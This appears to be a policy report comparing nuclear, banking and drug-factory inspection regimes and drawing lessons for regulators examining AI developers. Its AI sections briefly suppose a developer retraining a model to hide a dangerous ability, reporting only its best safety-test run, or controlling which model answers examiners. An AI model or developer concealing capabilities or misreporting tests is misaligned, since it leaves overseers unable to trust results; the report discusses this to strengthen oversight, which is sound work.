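The NRC's predecessor tried out resident inspectors from 1974 to 1976. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC assigned the first 20 in 1978 and sped up the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1981, every operating plant site had a resident inspector.

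The NRC now generally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. They work full time at the plant and have an office there. Federal regulations require the operator to give inspectors who have passed the security and radiation checks the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Residents also inspect at night and on weekends, so the operator cannot count on any shift going uninspected.

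The NRC's limits on familiarity are stricter than the OCC's.

| | OCC, large banks | NRC, nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Longest posting | Five years for the examiner in charge; most other examiners had no limit in 2018 | Seven years at one plant for every resident |
| Experience elsewhere | Lead experts compare banks | Each resident spends at least one week a year inspecting another site |
| Second look | Lead experts and managers | Inspectors from regional offices |
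| Personal ties | Financial disclosure; examiners must stay out of cases in which they have a conflict | Residents must disclose earlier relationships with plant staff and are discouraged from social events with them |

The social rule is hard to follow because resident inspectors typically live near the plant (NRC, 2022), so some of its employees may be their neighbours.

Until the late 1990s, resident inspectors had to move after five years. NRC (1997) staff reviewing the programme wrote that this rule "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but they were planning to try a seven-year limit to balance objectivity against experience. Their view of the rule's effect was the agency's judgement of its own programme rather than a measurement. According to an older NRC document, the inspector may lose money and uproot a family by moving, and the agency loses someone who knows the plant.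 The NRC (2026) typically allows about three months for the outgoing resident to hand over to the new one.

Inspectors stationed on site can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant.

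The NRC is now relying more heavily on its residents. In March 2026, it approved changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38% (American Nuclear Society, *NRC adopts ROP updates*). According to an NRC fact sheet, each operating plant will keep two residents, while inspections by regional teams will become smaller and less frequent. The changes preserve daily access but reduce scrutiny by inspectors who do not work at the plant every day.

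### How common capture is

In *Bank Supervision* (2021), a review of the economic research, Hirtle and Kovner call the evidence mixed on whether career incentives affect supervision. They report that more recent work suggests capture "might not play a large role", at least in the United States and Europe. Both worked at the New York Fed, which Beim had criticised, so there is reason to check the underlying studies.

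*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, compares how federal and state examiners treated the same US banks. The comparison was possible because many banks alternate between the two on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. They attributed the gap mainly to how much weight each agency gave to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources.

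Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that US regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied. This looks like regulatory capture. Those banks were also riskier than others, so better conduct is an unlikely explanation.

Neither study compares residents with examiners who work elsewhere. Lobbying can also influence an agency's leaders without involving the examiners at the bank. And cultural capture is hard to measure, because an examiner can slowly come to trust a bank's managers without any job offer or payment that a researcher could count.

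The OCC's checks provide limited evidence on whether job offers from banks bias examiners. When examiners leave to work for a bank, the agency may have a colleague reread their recent work for signs of bias. GAO looked at 86 questionnaires about such moves and 16 of these reviews from 2015 to 2017. One questionnaire and one review pointed to possible ethics violations, which suggests that blatant cases are rare. However, three employees had worked on matters involving their new employer within the previous year, and the OCC had not reviewed their work. Reviewers also had incomplete files because examination teams deleted their drafts.

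On this evidence, firms seem to bribe examiners with job offers only rarely. Examiners' deference to firms is better documented, but mostly through interviews and individual cases, and none of these studies shows that being stationed on site causes it. The case for checking resident examiners' work is therefore stronger than the case for removing them.

### Keeping residents independent at an AI developer

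Rotation would be awkward in AI. There are so few leading developers that an examiner who left one would soon be working at a direct competitor and might bring the first developer's secrets. An agency could instead bring resident examiners back to its own offices for a year between postings. It would also have to accept periods when a new examiner is still learning, and a developer might release a new model during a three-month handover.

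Specialists who work across companies can make comparisons that a resident examiner can't. One team could examine every developer's tests for biological weapons risk and see which were weak. The 2013 review of the OCC also recommended giving such specialists a formal way to appeal to senior managers when they disagree with the examiner in charge. The specialists need to see the evidence itself, not only the resident's summary. The 2016 team proposed secure links so that examiners could read a bank's data from agency offices, and a secure room at the bank for visits. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement for test results and meeting minutes while the weights stayed on the developer's machines.

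If a manager drops or softens a resident examiner's finding, the manager should write down why, and the resident should be able to attach a dissent. Keeping this record takes little effort and doesn't reduce the resident's access. It addresses Beim's complaint more directly than moving residents' desks does.

GAO notes that agencies can bar departing staff from joining a supervised firm for a time, but that too many restrictions shrink the pool of people willing to work for the regulator. This could be a serious problem in AI, where the people who understand the models best can often earn far more working for developers.

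Residents at an AI developer would also need a different kind of access from nuclear inspectors, who can check a pump for leaks in person at any hour. Walking around an AI company's office reveals little about whether a model has just failed a safety test, so residents would need to be able to open training logs, test results and incident reports without asking each time. The digital equivalent of the NRC's rule on unannounced arrivals would forbid the developer to tell the staff under examination which files the residents had opened.

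## FDA inspections of drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories that make medicines for the American market, including more than 2,700 outside the United States. On a foreign trip, its investigators typically visit three factories in three weeks, so they have about a week at each to check whether the records match what happens on the production lines. The FDA usually inspects American factories without warning, but it has long given foreign ones months of notice, which gives them time to prepare.

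### How the FDA chooses factories

FDA investigators carry out three main types of inspection, according to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). In a preapproval inspection, they check that the manufacturing data in a company's drug application are authentic and that the factory can make the drug to the required standard. Surveillance inspections cover factories whose drugs are already on sale. They examine systems that all of a factory's products depend on, such as quality control, packaging and the laboratory. For-cause inspections follow up a specific concern, such as a patient's complaint or an earlier violation.

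The FDA can't do a surveillance inspection of every factory every year, so it scores each one on its characteristics, the risks of its products and the time since its last inspection. Factories that the FDA has never inspected, or hasn't inspected for five years, go on the inspection list whatever their score. GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022) describes the plan for fiscal 2020. The FDA knew of about 4,200 factories and had the resources for 1,500 surveillance inspections. It set aside 450 for factories that were new or overdue and 1,050 for those with the highest risk scores.

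The FDA's catalogue of factories has also contained errors. In fiscal 2017 and 2018, about 40% of the inspections assigned to its China office were for factories that turned out not to need one. Local staff then began phoning newly registered factories to check their details, and the share fell below 10%. Factories missing from the catalogue are a harder problem. FDA officials told GAO that a substantial number of factories supplying the US indirectly have never registered, so the FDA may not know they exist.

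### From arrival to classification

Investigators usually arrive during working hours and ask for the most responsible person on site. They show their credentials and hand over Form 482, the official notice of inspection, according to *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026), a report on a talk by Ivy Sweeney, a deputy director of the FDA's drug inspectorate. Outside the US, they issue this form only at American military facilities, according to *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025).

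The investigators then examine the production floor and read the factory's procedures and records. They meet managers daily to discuss their findings. They can take away copies of records and samples of the drugs, so the company can't alter that evidence afterwards.

Before leaving, investigators who have found problems give the managers a Form 483, which lists conditions they think may break the law. The form isn't a final ruling, and companies usually reply within 15 working days. The investigators also write a full report and recommend one of three classifications, but their supervisors, and sometimes other FDA officials, make the final decision on which one applies.

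| Classification | What the FDA found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | No deficiencies, or insignificant ones | The FDA takes no further action |
| Voluntary action indicated | Deficiencies that don't justify regulatory action | The company decides how to correct them |
| Official action indicated | Serious deficiencies | The FDA may send a warning letter, block imports or go to court |

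In fiscal 2019, 13% of drug inspections ended in the most serious classification.

FDA officials can overrule an investigator's recommendation. In 1998, GAO found that they often chose a milder classification, which made the FDA less likely to return and check that the factory had fixed its problems. Results also vary between investigators. *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* reports that in 2024, members of Congress complained of "tremendous variation" in the results of inspections in India and China. Some investigators consistently found violations and others found none. The lawmakers suspected differences in competence, and possibly misconduct, but some investigators may have visited worse factories.

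### The penalty for obstruction

A company that obstructs an inspection can lose the right to sell the drugs made at that factory. Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as "adulterated" if the factory's owner or staff delay, deny or limit an inspection, or refuse to let investigators in. The FDA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* prohibits the sale of adulterated drugs across state lines. It separately prohibits refusing entry, inspection or access to required records.

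The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) gives examples of how a factory may unlawfully obstruct an inspection. Staff might leave an investigator in a conference room without the necessary documents, or close a working area until a later date without a good reason. Reasonable delays are allowed, such as making an investigator put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area.

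The rule deters companies from openly refusing an inspection more than it deters them from hiding evidence. A manager could shred a laboratory notebook the night before an inspection and then let the investigators in without any visible delay.

### Records in the waste

In July 2013, the FDA sent a warning letter to the Indian drug maker Wockhardt about its factory in Waluj. In a waste area, investigators had found unofficial records, torn in half, for about 75 batches of injectable drugs. Some showed that a batch had failed a visual check for defects, while the official record listed the same batch as having passed. When an investigator asked an employee to fetch torn records from the waste, the employee brought back about 20 papers that didn't include the ones the investigator had seen. The investigator went back and found that someone had moved those records to a different bag.

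If the FDA had asked Wockhardt to send its batch records, it would presumably have received the official ones, which were tidy and showed that the drugs had passed. An examiner reading them in an office would have had little reason to suspect that a second set existed.

Investigators found something similar in late 2022 at a factory in Gujarat where Intas, another Indian company, made cancer drugs. A truck outside was full of bags of shredded documents, and a laboratory analyst had torn up weighing slips and poured acid on them. Nobody could fully reconstruct the documents, but the investigators could still report that staff had destroyed them. By the time the FDA sent a warning letter in July 2023, Intas had stopped production at the factory and American hospitals were running short of cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug.

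These cases show that people on site can detect tampering that paperwork would conceal, but not how often investigators succeed. Both discoveries depended on investigators reaching the waste before it was gone, and a factory with several weeks' warning has time to empty its bins.

### Weeks of notice

The notice foreign factories received before an inspection depended mostly on where the investigators were based. US-based investigators gave 10 to 12 weeks, while those in the FDA's offices in India and China gave no more than five days, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Foreign For-Cause Drug Inspection Program* (2022), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the FDA's parent department. The FDA often gave notice even when it had reason for suspicion, announcing 59% of the audit's foreign for-cause inspections at factories with a history of violations.

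The FDA had practical reasons for giving advance notice of foreign inspections. Sweeney lists visas, travel, staff safety, translators and the high cost of the trip. Notice also helps ensure that the right records and employees are available, which matters if the investigators have to fly home on a fixed date.

Investigators told GAO that advance notice makes it harder to see how a factory runs from day to day. A company can use the time to fix real faults, which is good for patients if the repairs last. It can also clean up temporarily, coach its staff or get rid of records.

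In May 2025, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad. It said that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign factories were given advance notice. This suggests that factories can't hide everything even when they have notice, but it doesn't show how much they hide, because foreign factories may be worse to begin with, or the FDA may choose riskier ones to inspect. To measure the effect of notice, the FDA would have to compare similar factories in the same country, with and without warning.

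### Trials of surprise inspections

The FDA first tried short-notice inspections in India between January 2014 and August 2015, when it cut the warning to one business day or less. According to the trade report *FDA increases Number of unannounced Inspections*, the agency wanted to stop factories from falsifying documents before a visit, and it visited factories of Sun Pharmaceuticals and Dr Reddy's, among others. *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* describes the trial as a success that exposed significant hidden problems, but gives no figures.

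The FDA ended the trial partly because it had started without a proper protocol or criteria for judging the results. Older inspections couldn't make up for this, because until June 2020 the FDA didn't systematically record which foreign inspections it had announced. It kept one useful change from the trial and no longer involved factories in its investigators' visas and hotel bookings. Even so, in 2025 the FDA said it would clarify its policies so that investigators could refuse hotels and taxis arranged by companies, since arranging a taxi tells a company when the investigator will arrive.

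A better-planned pilot began in India and China in March 2022. The FDA wrote an evaluation plan in advance and decided to compare the violations found, the time spent and the costs.

| | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the factory | 72 hours or less | Eight weeks or more |
| Target for both countries together | About 250 inspections | About 250 inspections |
| Started in India by May 2024 | 94 | 20 |
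| Started in China by May 2024 | 16 | 12 |

Some factories in the pilot got less than an hour's notice of an "unannounced" inspection, but others got 72 hours, which is plenty of time to shred documents. If the results combine both kinds of visit, they may understate what a true surprise inspection can reveal.

The pilot has also moved slowly. In May 2024, 44% of the unannounced inspections were under way, but only 13% of the announced ones were. Sweeney reported in October 2025 that the pilot was about 61% complete and the evaluation was still in progress. By March 2026, the pilot was about 62% complete, according to Eglovitch.

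Even the full pilot may detect only large effects on the final classifications. Suppose 13% of announced inspections end in the most serious classification, the overall rate for drug inspections in fiscal 2019. With 250 inspections of each kind, the pilot would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an increase to about 22%, and it could easily miss a smaller one. The number of individual violations, which the FDA also plans to compare, should be a more sensitive measure.

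The FDA hasn't waited for the results. In August 2026, two senior FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, wrote in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that unannounced inspections are a more effective way to assess a factory's true quality. They reported how many of these inspections the two foreign offices had made, but not what the inspections had found.

| | India office | China office |
|---|---|---|
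| Unannounced share, fiscal 2025 | 47% of 139 inspections | 19% of 192 inspections |
| Unannounced share, fiscal 2026 to date | 87% of 76 inspections | 61% of 114 inspections |

The percentages make the change in India look larger than it is. They work out to about 65 unannounced inspections in fiscal 2025 and 66 so far in fiscal 2026. The share has risen mainly because announced inspections have fallen from about 74 to 10. In China, unannounced inspections have roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70. These figures leave out inspections by US-based investigators, who carried out most foreign drug inspections before the pandemic.

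The shift also complicates the pilot, which still needs announced inspections for comparison. If factories in India now expect a visit at any time, those given eight weeks' notice may no longer behave as they did before.

### Interpreters supplied by the factory

A surprise visit doesn't help much if the investigators can't understand what people tell them. In countries where staff don't speak English, the FDA has typically relied on the factory to provide an interpreter. GAO reports that the FDA has acknowledged in its own documents that it can't judge how competent these interpreters are or independently check that their translations are accurate and complete.

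The interpreter may be loyal to the factory or depend on it for a salary. A laboratory worker who wants to report a forged test result would have to do so through this person. The interpreter could also soften an answer or turn a vague reply into a confident one. A GAO official told Congress in 2024 that using such interpreters "raises serious concerns" about accuracy (Schneider, 2024, *Lawmakers voice concerns over FDA's foreign inspection program*). The evidence is mostly investigators' worries rather than proven mistranslations, though an investigator who doesn't speak the language is unlikely to catch a mistranslation.

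The FDA has designed a second pilot that would use State Department interpreters in 34 to 119 inspections in mainland China and compare the results with those from inspections that use the factories' interpreters. In May 2024 the FDA said the pilot was unlikely to start before October of that year because the agency was putting the surprise inspections first.

Under the FDA guidance, a factory may have a reasonable excuse for handing over records late if the investigator wants them in English and no translation is ready. A factory inspected without warning can therefore still gain some time through translation, unless the investigators bring someone who can read the originals.

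### Staff, safety and visas

For safety reasons, the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit in the pilot, while most foreign inspections used to have only one. Unless two people finish much faster, each surprise visit uses staff time that could have gone to another factory. Some trips also achieve little. In the first phase in India, investigators found that one factory had gone out of business and another wasn't ready for an inspection, so they went to a different factory the next day.

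The FDA is short of drug investigators. GAO found that vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Seven of the nine posts in China were empty, as were four of the seven in India. The main US-based group, which has about 230 posts, hired 105 people and lost 105 between October 2021 and June 2024. New investigators need two to three years of experience before they can inspect foreign factories alone, so a new hire can't immediately replace an experienced investigator.

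Officials said travel was the main reason investigators left. One investigator traveled for 41 hours to reach a Monday inspection in China, and another described being assaulted on a foreign trip. Most of those who left the main group took other jobs within the FDA, often with the same pay and less travel.

The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023, down from 1,671 in fiscal 2019. Officials attributed the drop to reduced staff capacity. In March 2026 the inspectorate for human and animal drugs had just over 200 staff, and Eglovitch reports that it hoped to add about 45 within a year or so.

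Visa requirements also make surprise inspections harder. US-based investigators may need several months to get a visa and arrange travel, whereas those who live in India or China can visit a factory at short notice. This makes the empty posts in the foreign offices especially damaging. A new visa process and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security also slowed the pilot in China. An agency that needs a foreign government's permission to enter the country can't fully control when its inspectors arrive, even if the factory gets no notice.

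### Timing and translation at an AI developer

An AI developer could tamper with some kinds of evidence faster than a drug factory can. An employee can delete an incident report in seconds or change a model's instructions in minutes. Retraining a model to hide a dangerous ability would probably take longer. Three days' notice might therefore be acceptable before testing the weights but far too long before inspecting internal records. A regulator could ask for the records without warning, copy them on the first day and agree with the developer on a date for the slower tests.

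Surprise visits should also be cheaper than in the drug industry. There are so few leading developers that a regulator could base staff near each one, much as the FDA has offices in India and China. But a regulator inspecting a developer in another country would face the same visa problems.

The Wockhardt case suggests that examiners should look for records the developer hasn't offered. A developer might run a safety test five times and put only the best result in the official file. Each run uses computing power, so examiners could compare the list of jobs on the company's computers with the tests it reported. They would need to get that list directly from the system, before anyone could edit it.

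Examiners who can't search the developer's databases themselves also depend on an interpreter, even when everyone speaks English. They have to ask one of the developer's engineers to run the search, and the engineer decides what the question means, where to look and which results to pass on. The examiners can be in the same room and still see only what the company selects. To be independent, they need their own staff to write the searches and read the code, and the right to choose when they arrive.

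A rule like the FDA's on obstruction would give AI developers a stronger reason to cooperate than a fine. A large developer might pay the daily fines in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for a while, but under this rule it couldn't sell the model until the inspection went ahead. The cisplatin shortage shows the difficulty with such a rule. A regulator might hesitate to take a model off the market if hospitals and businesses relied on it.

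## Remote assessments of drug factories during the pandemic

In March 2020, the FDA stopped all but its most urgent drug inspections and began assessing many factories remotely. It read other countries' inspection reports, had companies send in their records and, in a few cases, watched production by live video. Bank examiners also switched to remote work that spring, but they had far more practice because they already did much of their job from their desks. The FDA had previously used its power to request records in place of a visit for only ten factories, all in places its investigators avoided because of travel warnings.

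### The fall in inspections

*Inspections* (Mezher, 2021) reports that the FDA made three foreign drug inspections between March and September 2020, compared with more than 600 over the same months in earlier years. It visited a Canadian maker of hand sanitizer, a German maker of active ingredients and an Indian company that had applied to sell chloroquine tablets. Inspections in the United States fell from about 400 to 52.

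The table uses figures from GAO. The US fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2021 was the first to fall wholly within the pandemic.

| Fiscal year | Foreign | India | China | Domestic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 305 | 167 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 155 | 30 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 9 | 25 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 83 | 17 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 212 | 90 | 444 | 1,065 |

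The FDA returned to normal operations in the United States in July 2021 and began to do so abroad by March 2022. In between, staff who already lived in India and China made some of the few inspections there.

In *FDA Global Drug Inspections*, Cuddy, Lu and Ridley (2023) studied inspection data from 2012 to 2022 and found that drug manufacturing and imports had no drop comparable to the drop in inspections. In 2022, foreign inspections were still 79% below their 2019 level and domestic ones 35% below. The FDA's budget and staffing had held steady, but it was using far more resources per inspection. *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, adds that the number of days spent inspecting had recovered, but inspectors were visiting fewer factories.

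Travel bans explain only part of this. Ridley points out that Mexico reopened to travellers in 2020, yet the FDA inspected no drug factory there until 2022. Visits to factories with known problems may also take longer, so each investigator could make fewer of them. The study ends before the partial recovery of fiscal 2023, when foreign inspections more than doubled.

### Reports from foreign regulators

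A 2012 law lets the FDA accept inspection reports from foreign regulators if it has checked that their inspections meet US requirements. The FDA now has agreements to do this with the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. A good report can replace a routine FDA visit entirely. It also has a large advantage over company-supplied records or video, because an independent inspector has been inside the factory.

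The FDA used about 100 of these reports for factories in the regulators' own countries in fiscal 2019 and more than 160 in fiscal 2020. The number then fell because the European inspectors had also cut back their visits, but it reached almost 200 in fiscal 2023.

The reports were much less useful in India and China, where the FDA had lost most of its access. It substituted European reports on factories outside Europe about 30 times in fiscal 2021 and fewer than five times in fiscal 2023. European regulators inspect less in those two countries than the FDA does. Some factories there also make drugs for Europe and America in separate buildings or on separate production lines, so a European inspector may never have seen the building or line that supplies America.

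Differences in the rules also limit what a foreign report can cover. The US, unlike some other countries, requires companies to make penicillin in separate facilities. European regulators treat anti-cavity toothpaste as a cosmetic, while the FDA regulates it as a drug. Reports from regulators that have no agreement with the FDA take more work to use, because FDA staff have to assess them individually. One such report was three pages long and had too little detail to be useful.

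### Records on request

The same 2012 law lets the FDA require a drug factory to send any records that investigators could inspect on site, either before a visit or instead of one. Mezher reports that in fiscal 2020 the FDA made more than 310 such requests in place of surveillance inspections and over 130 to support decisions on drug applications. In fiscal 2021, it carried out nearly 600 remote records reviews to gather information it would normally have collected on an inspection. About half of these reviews covered foreign factories.

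All six industry groups that GAO interviewed said companies had trouble understanding what the FDA wanted in these broad reviews. Some companies sent large volumes of documents, hoping the right ones were among them. Three of the ten investigators GAO spoke to had received the wrong documents. Excluding travel, a review took about as long as an inspection, so officials preferred to inspect on site when they could.

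Narrower requests worked better. In 2020, the FDA found that some hand sanitizers labelled as ethanol contained methanol, which can be fatal if swallowed. It sent manufacturers about 700 requests to find out whether they were testing for contaminants. It sent about 170 more after cough syrups and other liquid medicines contaminated with diethylene glycol or ethylene glycol were linked to more than 300 deaths outside the US, mostly of young children. These roughly 870 requests were more than twice the number of inspections the FDA made in fiscal 2021.

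A company that had never tested its ingredients could not send the FDA test results. When manufacturers did not answer its requests or answered inadequately, the FDA sent warning letters and placed companies on import alert, which allows it to detain their products at the border. It could therefore block a suspicious product without first proving that a particular bottle was contaminated.

Requests also helped the FDA avoid unnecessary trips. Between fiscal 2021 and 2023, the agency sent more than 500 to find out whether a factory needed an inspection. In over 200 cases, it concluded that no inspection was needed, for example because the factory made no drugs for the American market.

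A records request is much less effective against a company that forges its records, and it would probably not have exposed the torn papers at Wockhardt's factory. A company also has time to prepare its answer, since the FDA normally allows 15 days, or 30 if the records need translating. FDA staff can ask the factory's most responsible person to sign a statement that the records are accurate, which may deter some managers from lying but doesn't help the FDA detect a lie.

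The FDA has also tried requesting records before a visit. Pink Sheet's *FDA Pilot Finds That Advance Records Yield More Inspection Findings* reports that investigators in a pilot found more problems but didn't finish faster. This suggests that the main benefit of reading records in advance is a better inspection.

### Who holds the camera

In a remote interactive evaluation, FDA staff interview employees by video call, read documents on a shared screen and watch a live tour of the factory. The FDA issued guidance on these evaluations in April 2021, more than a year after it halted most inspections. It carried out only nine remote evaluations at drug factories from fiscal 2021 to 2023, all of them abroad.

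Some of the difficulties were practical. Staff in the US had to work through the night to match business hours in Asia, and the wireless signal often failed behind thick walls or near machinery. FDA officials told GAO that investigators can view only what the factory shows them, so they can't be sure they have seen the whole operation. Better equipment could solve some of the practical problems, but not this one. An investigator on site can walk into the next room or look into a bin, but one on a call has to ask an employee to do it.

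According to *FDA issues long-awaited pandemic remote inspections guidance* (Mezher, 2021), the FDA hosted the video calls on its own accounts for security reasons. Hosting a call gives the FDA little control over what it sees when the factory's staff point the camera. The guidance also allowed pre-recorded video, which a company can reshoot if something goes wrong.

The FDA seems to have recognised this limit. Under its 2021 guidance, the agency would probably need to visit a factory if it doubted the integrity of the factory's data, and a video evaluation could not replace a surveillance inspection. It therefore relied on video mainly where it had little reason to suspect deception.

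### Compulsory records, voluntary video

A drug company must hand over records when the FDA requests them under the 2012 law, but it can refuse a video tour. The FDA can take action if a manager stops an investigator from photographing a machine during an inspection, but not if the manager refuses to point the camera at that machine during a video call.

All nine evaluations therefore concerned products awaiting approval or emergency authorisation. The factories had a reason to cooperate, much as banks do when they want the ECB to approve a risk model. A factory whose drugs are already on sale has less to gain by agreeing, although if it refuses, the FDA can send investigators once travel is possible.

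The gap in the law also made records reviews less efficient. All six industry groups and four of the ten investigators said a phone call or virtual meeting could clear up which documents the FDA wanted. But officials believed that adding a live conversation would turn a compulsory review into a voluntary evaluation, which the company could decline. So some reviews took longer, with rounds of email. In its budget requests for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, the FDA asked for the power to require interactive evaluations.

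### Why the share of serious findings rose

The share of inspections that ended in the most serious classification rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021. The FDA had changed which factories it visited, postponing routine surveillance and giving priority to for-cause inspections, so the increase does not by itself show that factories had become much worse without regular visits.

That change could produce the whole increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ordinary inspections and 50% of for-cause inspections have serious results. If 7.5% of inspections are for-cause, the overall share is 13%:

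0.925 × 10% + 0.075 × 50% = 13%

If half of them are for-cause, the share rises to 30%, even though factories of each kind are no worse than before:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

Other evidence fits this explanation. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports that Cuddy and colleagues also found that the share of serious results doubled between 2019 and 2021, from 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones. Factories that the FDA inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of problems as those it didn't inspect. When routine inspections increased again in fiscal 2023, the share of serious results returned to about its earlier level, although the FDA had not yet classified all of that year's inspections.

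Quality may still have slipped at some factories. Cuddy and colleagues found that compliance tends to fall as time since the last inspection grows. They also argue that advance notice can't explain the rise in serious findings. To separate a real decline from a change in selection, researchers would need to compare the same type of inspection at factories with similar histories.

Although the percentage of inspections with serious findings rose, the number fell from about 217 (13% of 1,671) to about 110 (30% of 365). By choosing its targets carefully, the FDA made about half as many serious findings with just over a fifth as many inspections. Some of the missing cases may have turned up in records reviews, and others probably went unnoticed.

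These figures don't measure how well the remote methods worked, because they describe only factories that investigators visited. The FDA could test the methods by inspecting a random sample of factories soon after reviewing them remotely, then counting the problems it had missed. Outsiders can't easily make a rough comparison because, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes, the FDA publishes extensive data on inspections but nothing similar on remote assessments.

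### Practice in Europe and the UK

European and British regulators faced the same travel problems. Stephen Vinter, who heads laboratory inspection at the UK's medicines agency, said in *Conduct of remote inspections* that the agency gave priority to laboratories supporting COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. *Medicinal Product Development and Regulatory Agilities Implemented During the Early Phases*, a review from the industry's point of view, reports that national regulators carried out some factory inspections remotely and others in hybrid form.

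GAO compared the approaches of seven foreign regulators. EU members, like the FDA, still rely heavily on visiting foreign factories. The UK has fewer resources for this and bases most of its decisions about foreign manufacturers on other regulators' inspections. Neither the EU members nor the UK used a document review alone in place of an inspection or another regulator's report. Their inspectors read records as part of an interactive evaluation, so they could question the company as they read. FDA investigators hesitated to ask such questions.

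Both regulators cut back on interactive evaluations once travel resumed, as did the four others that had tried them. Two of the seven regulators said that inspectors on a video call couldn't observe body language that might reveal stress. Two were interested in reviewing documents first, then holding video interviews and finally making a short visit to check whatever they couldn't verify remotely.

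### The 2025 guidance

In June 2025, the FDA made remote assessments a lasting part of its oversight with *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025). The guidance covers records reviews and live video, neither of which it treats as a drug inspection. Investigators don't issue the Form 483 they would leave after a visit, but they may give the company a written list of possible violations.

Investigators can request read-only access to a company's databases or have its staff run searches for them. Live video remains voluntary, and the FDA says it won't punish a company solely for declining. The agency can request documents it saw during a video session, but it generally doesn't record the session, so a second investigator who doubts a colleague's account of a tour would usually have no recording to check.

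The penalties for withholding records are firmer. Under an FDA staff manual (FDA, 2025), a company that fails to answer a compulsory request can receive the most serious remote classification for that alone. The FDA may also treat a company's drugs as adulterated if the company delays or limits a planned inspection by unreasonably withholding records that investigators need for it. Since 2022, the FDA has also been able to demand records from medical device makers and from sites that carry out research for its decisions.

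FDA officials told GAO that they didn't plan to replace routine surveillance inspections with records reviews unless travel stopped again. They intended to keep using the reviews to decide which factories need a visit, investigate possible violations and support decisions on drug applications. All ten investigators in GAO's sample preferred visits except in limited circumstances, such as an application from a factory with a good record.

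The FDA is also combining remote work with short visits. In April 2026, it began a pilot of one-day assessments, mainly at lower-risk sites, and had completed about 46 when Foley & Lardner's *FDA's One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026) appeared. Most ended with no action indicated, as would be expected if the FDA chose sites where it anticipated few problems. Orientation alone can take up much of the first day of an ordinary inspection (BioProcess Online, 2026), so a one-day visit can work only if investigators have already read most of the records.

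### What remote work can replace

Records requests can replace a visit when the question is narrow and a missing answer is informative. If one company's model failed in a new way, an AI regulator could ask every developer whether it had tested for that failure and demand the results within two weeks. The regulator could never visit the hundreds of smaller companies that build products on these models, but it could send them the same request. It would learn which companies had not run the test, but it could not tell whether a company had sent only its best result.

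In one respect, working remotely should be less of a handicap at an AI developer than at a drug factory, because most of the evidence is already digital. A training log looks the same on a shared screen as it does in the developer's office. But an examiner who tests a model through the developer's account has the same problem as an investigator watching a video tour, because the developer controls which model answers the examiner's questions.

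The FDA and other regulators are trying a hybrid arrangement that deals with this problem. One country's inspectors go to the factory, and colleagues from other countries join them by video. The FDA had taken part in two of these inspections by May 2024, once on site and once remotely. The remote participants still see only what the camera shows, but a fellow regulator can control it. Similarly, a small team of inspectors at an AI developer could operate the equipment while specialists elsewhere directed the tests, and fewer experts would have to travel.

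For this to work, a regulator's legal powers should cover live questions and demonstrations as well as documents. Otherwise, its examiners may avoid useful phone calls for fear of making a compulsory request voluntary.

Reports from other countries' regulators could replace some examinations if those regulators had examined the same product. AI developers can offer different versions of a model, or different safeguards, in different markets, much as some factories in India run separate production lines. An American agency that received a European report would have to check whether the Europeans had tested the version sold in the United States.

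## Sensitive records held by the agency: the OCC email breach and the CFTC source code proposal

An agency that has firms send in their records, as the FDA did during the pandemic, must also protect them. In 2025 the OCC, which supervises US national banks, disclosed that for almost two years intruders had access to its email. Several of the largest banks then stopped sending it files electronically. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed letting government officials see trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The proposal met resistance before the agency had collected any code, and the agency dropped it in 2020.

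### The breach

The intruders used a service account (one meant for software rather than a person) with administrator privileges over the OCC's email system. With it, they could open staff mailboxes and read messages and attachments. Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, noticed the unusual activity and warned the agency on 11 February 2025, according to the OCC's (2025) letter to bank chief executives. The OCC disabled the account the next day.

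The intruders had been in the OCC's email system for about 21 months, since May 2023. They had access to roughly 150,000 emails in about 103 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, took these details from a draft letter to Congress and unnamed sources. In April 2025 it was still unclear who the intruders were.

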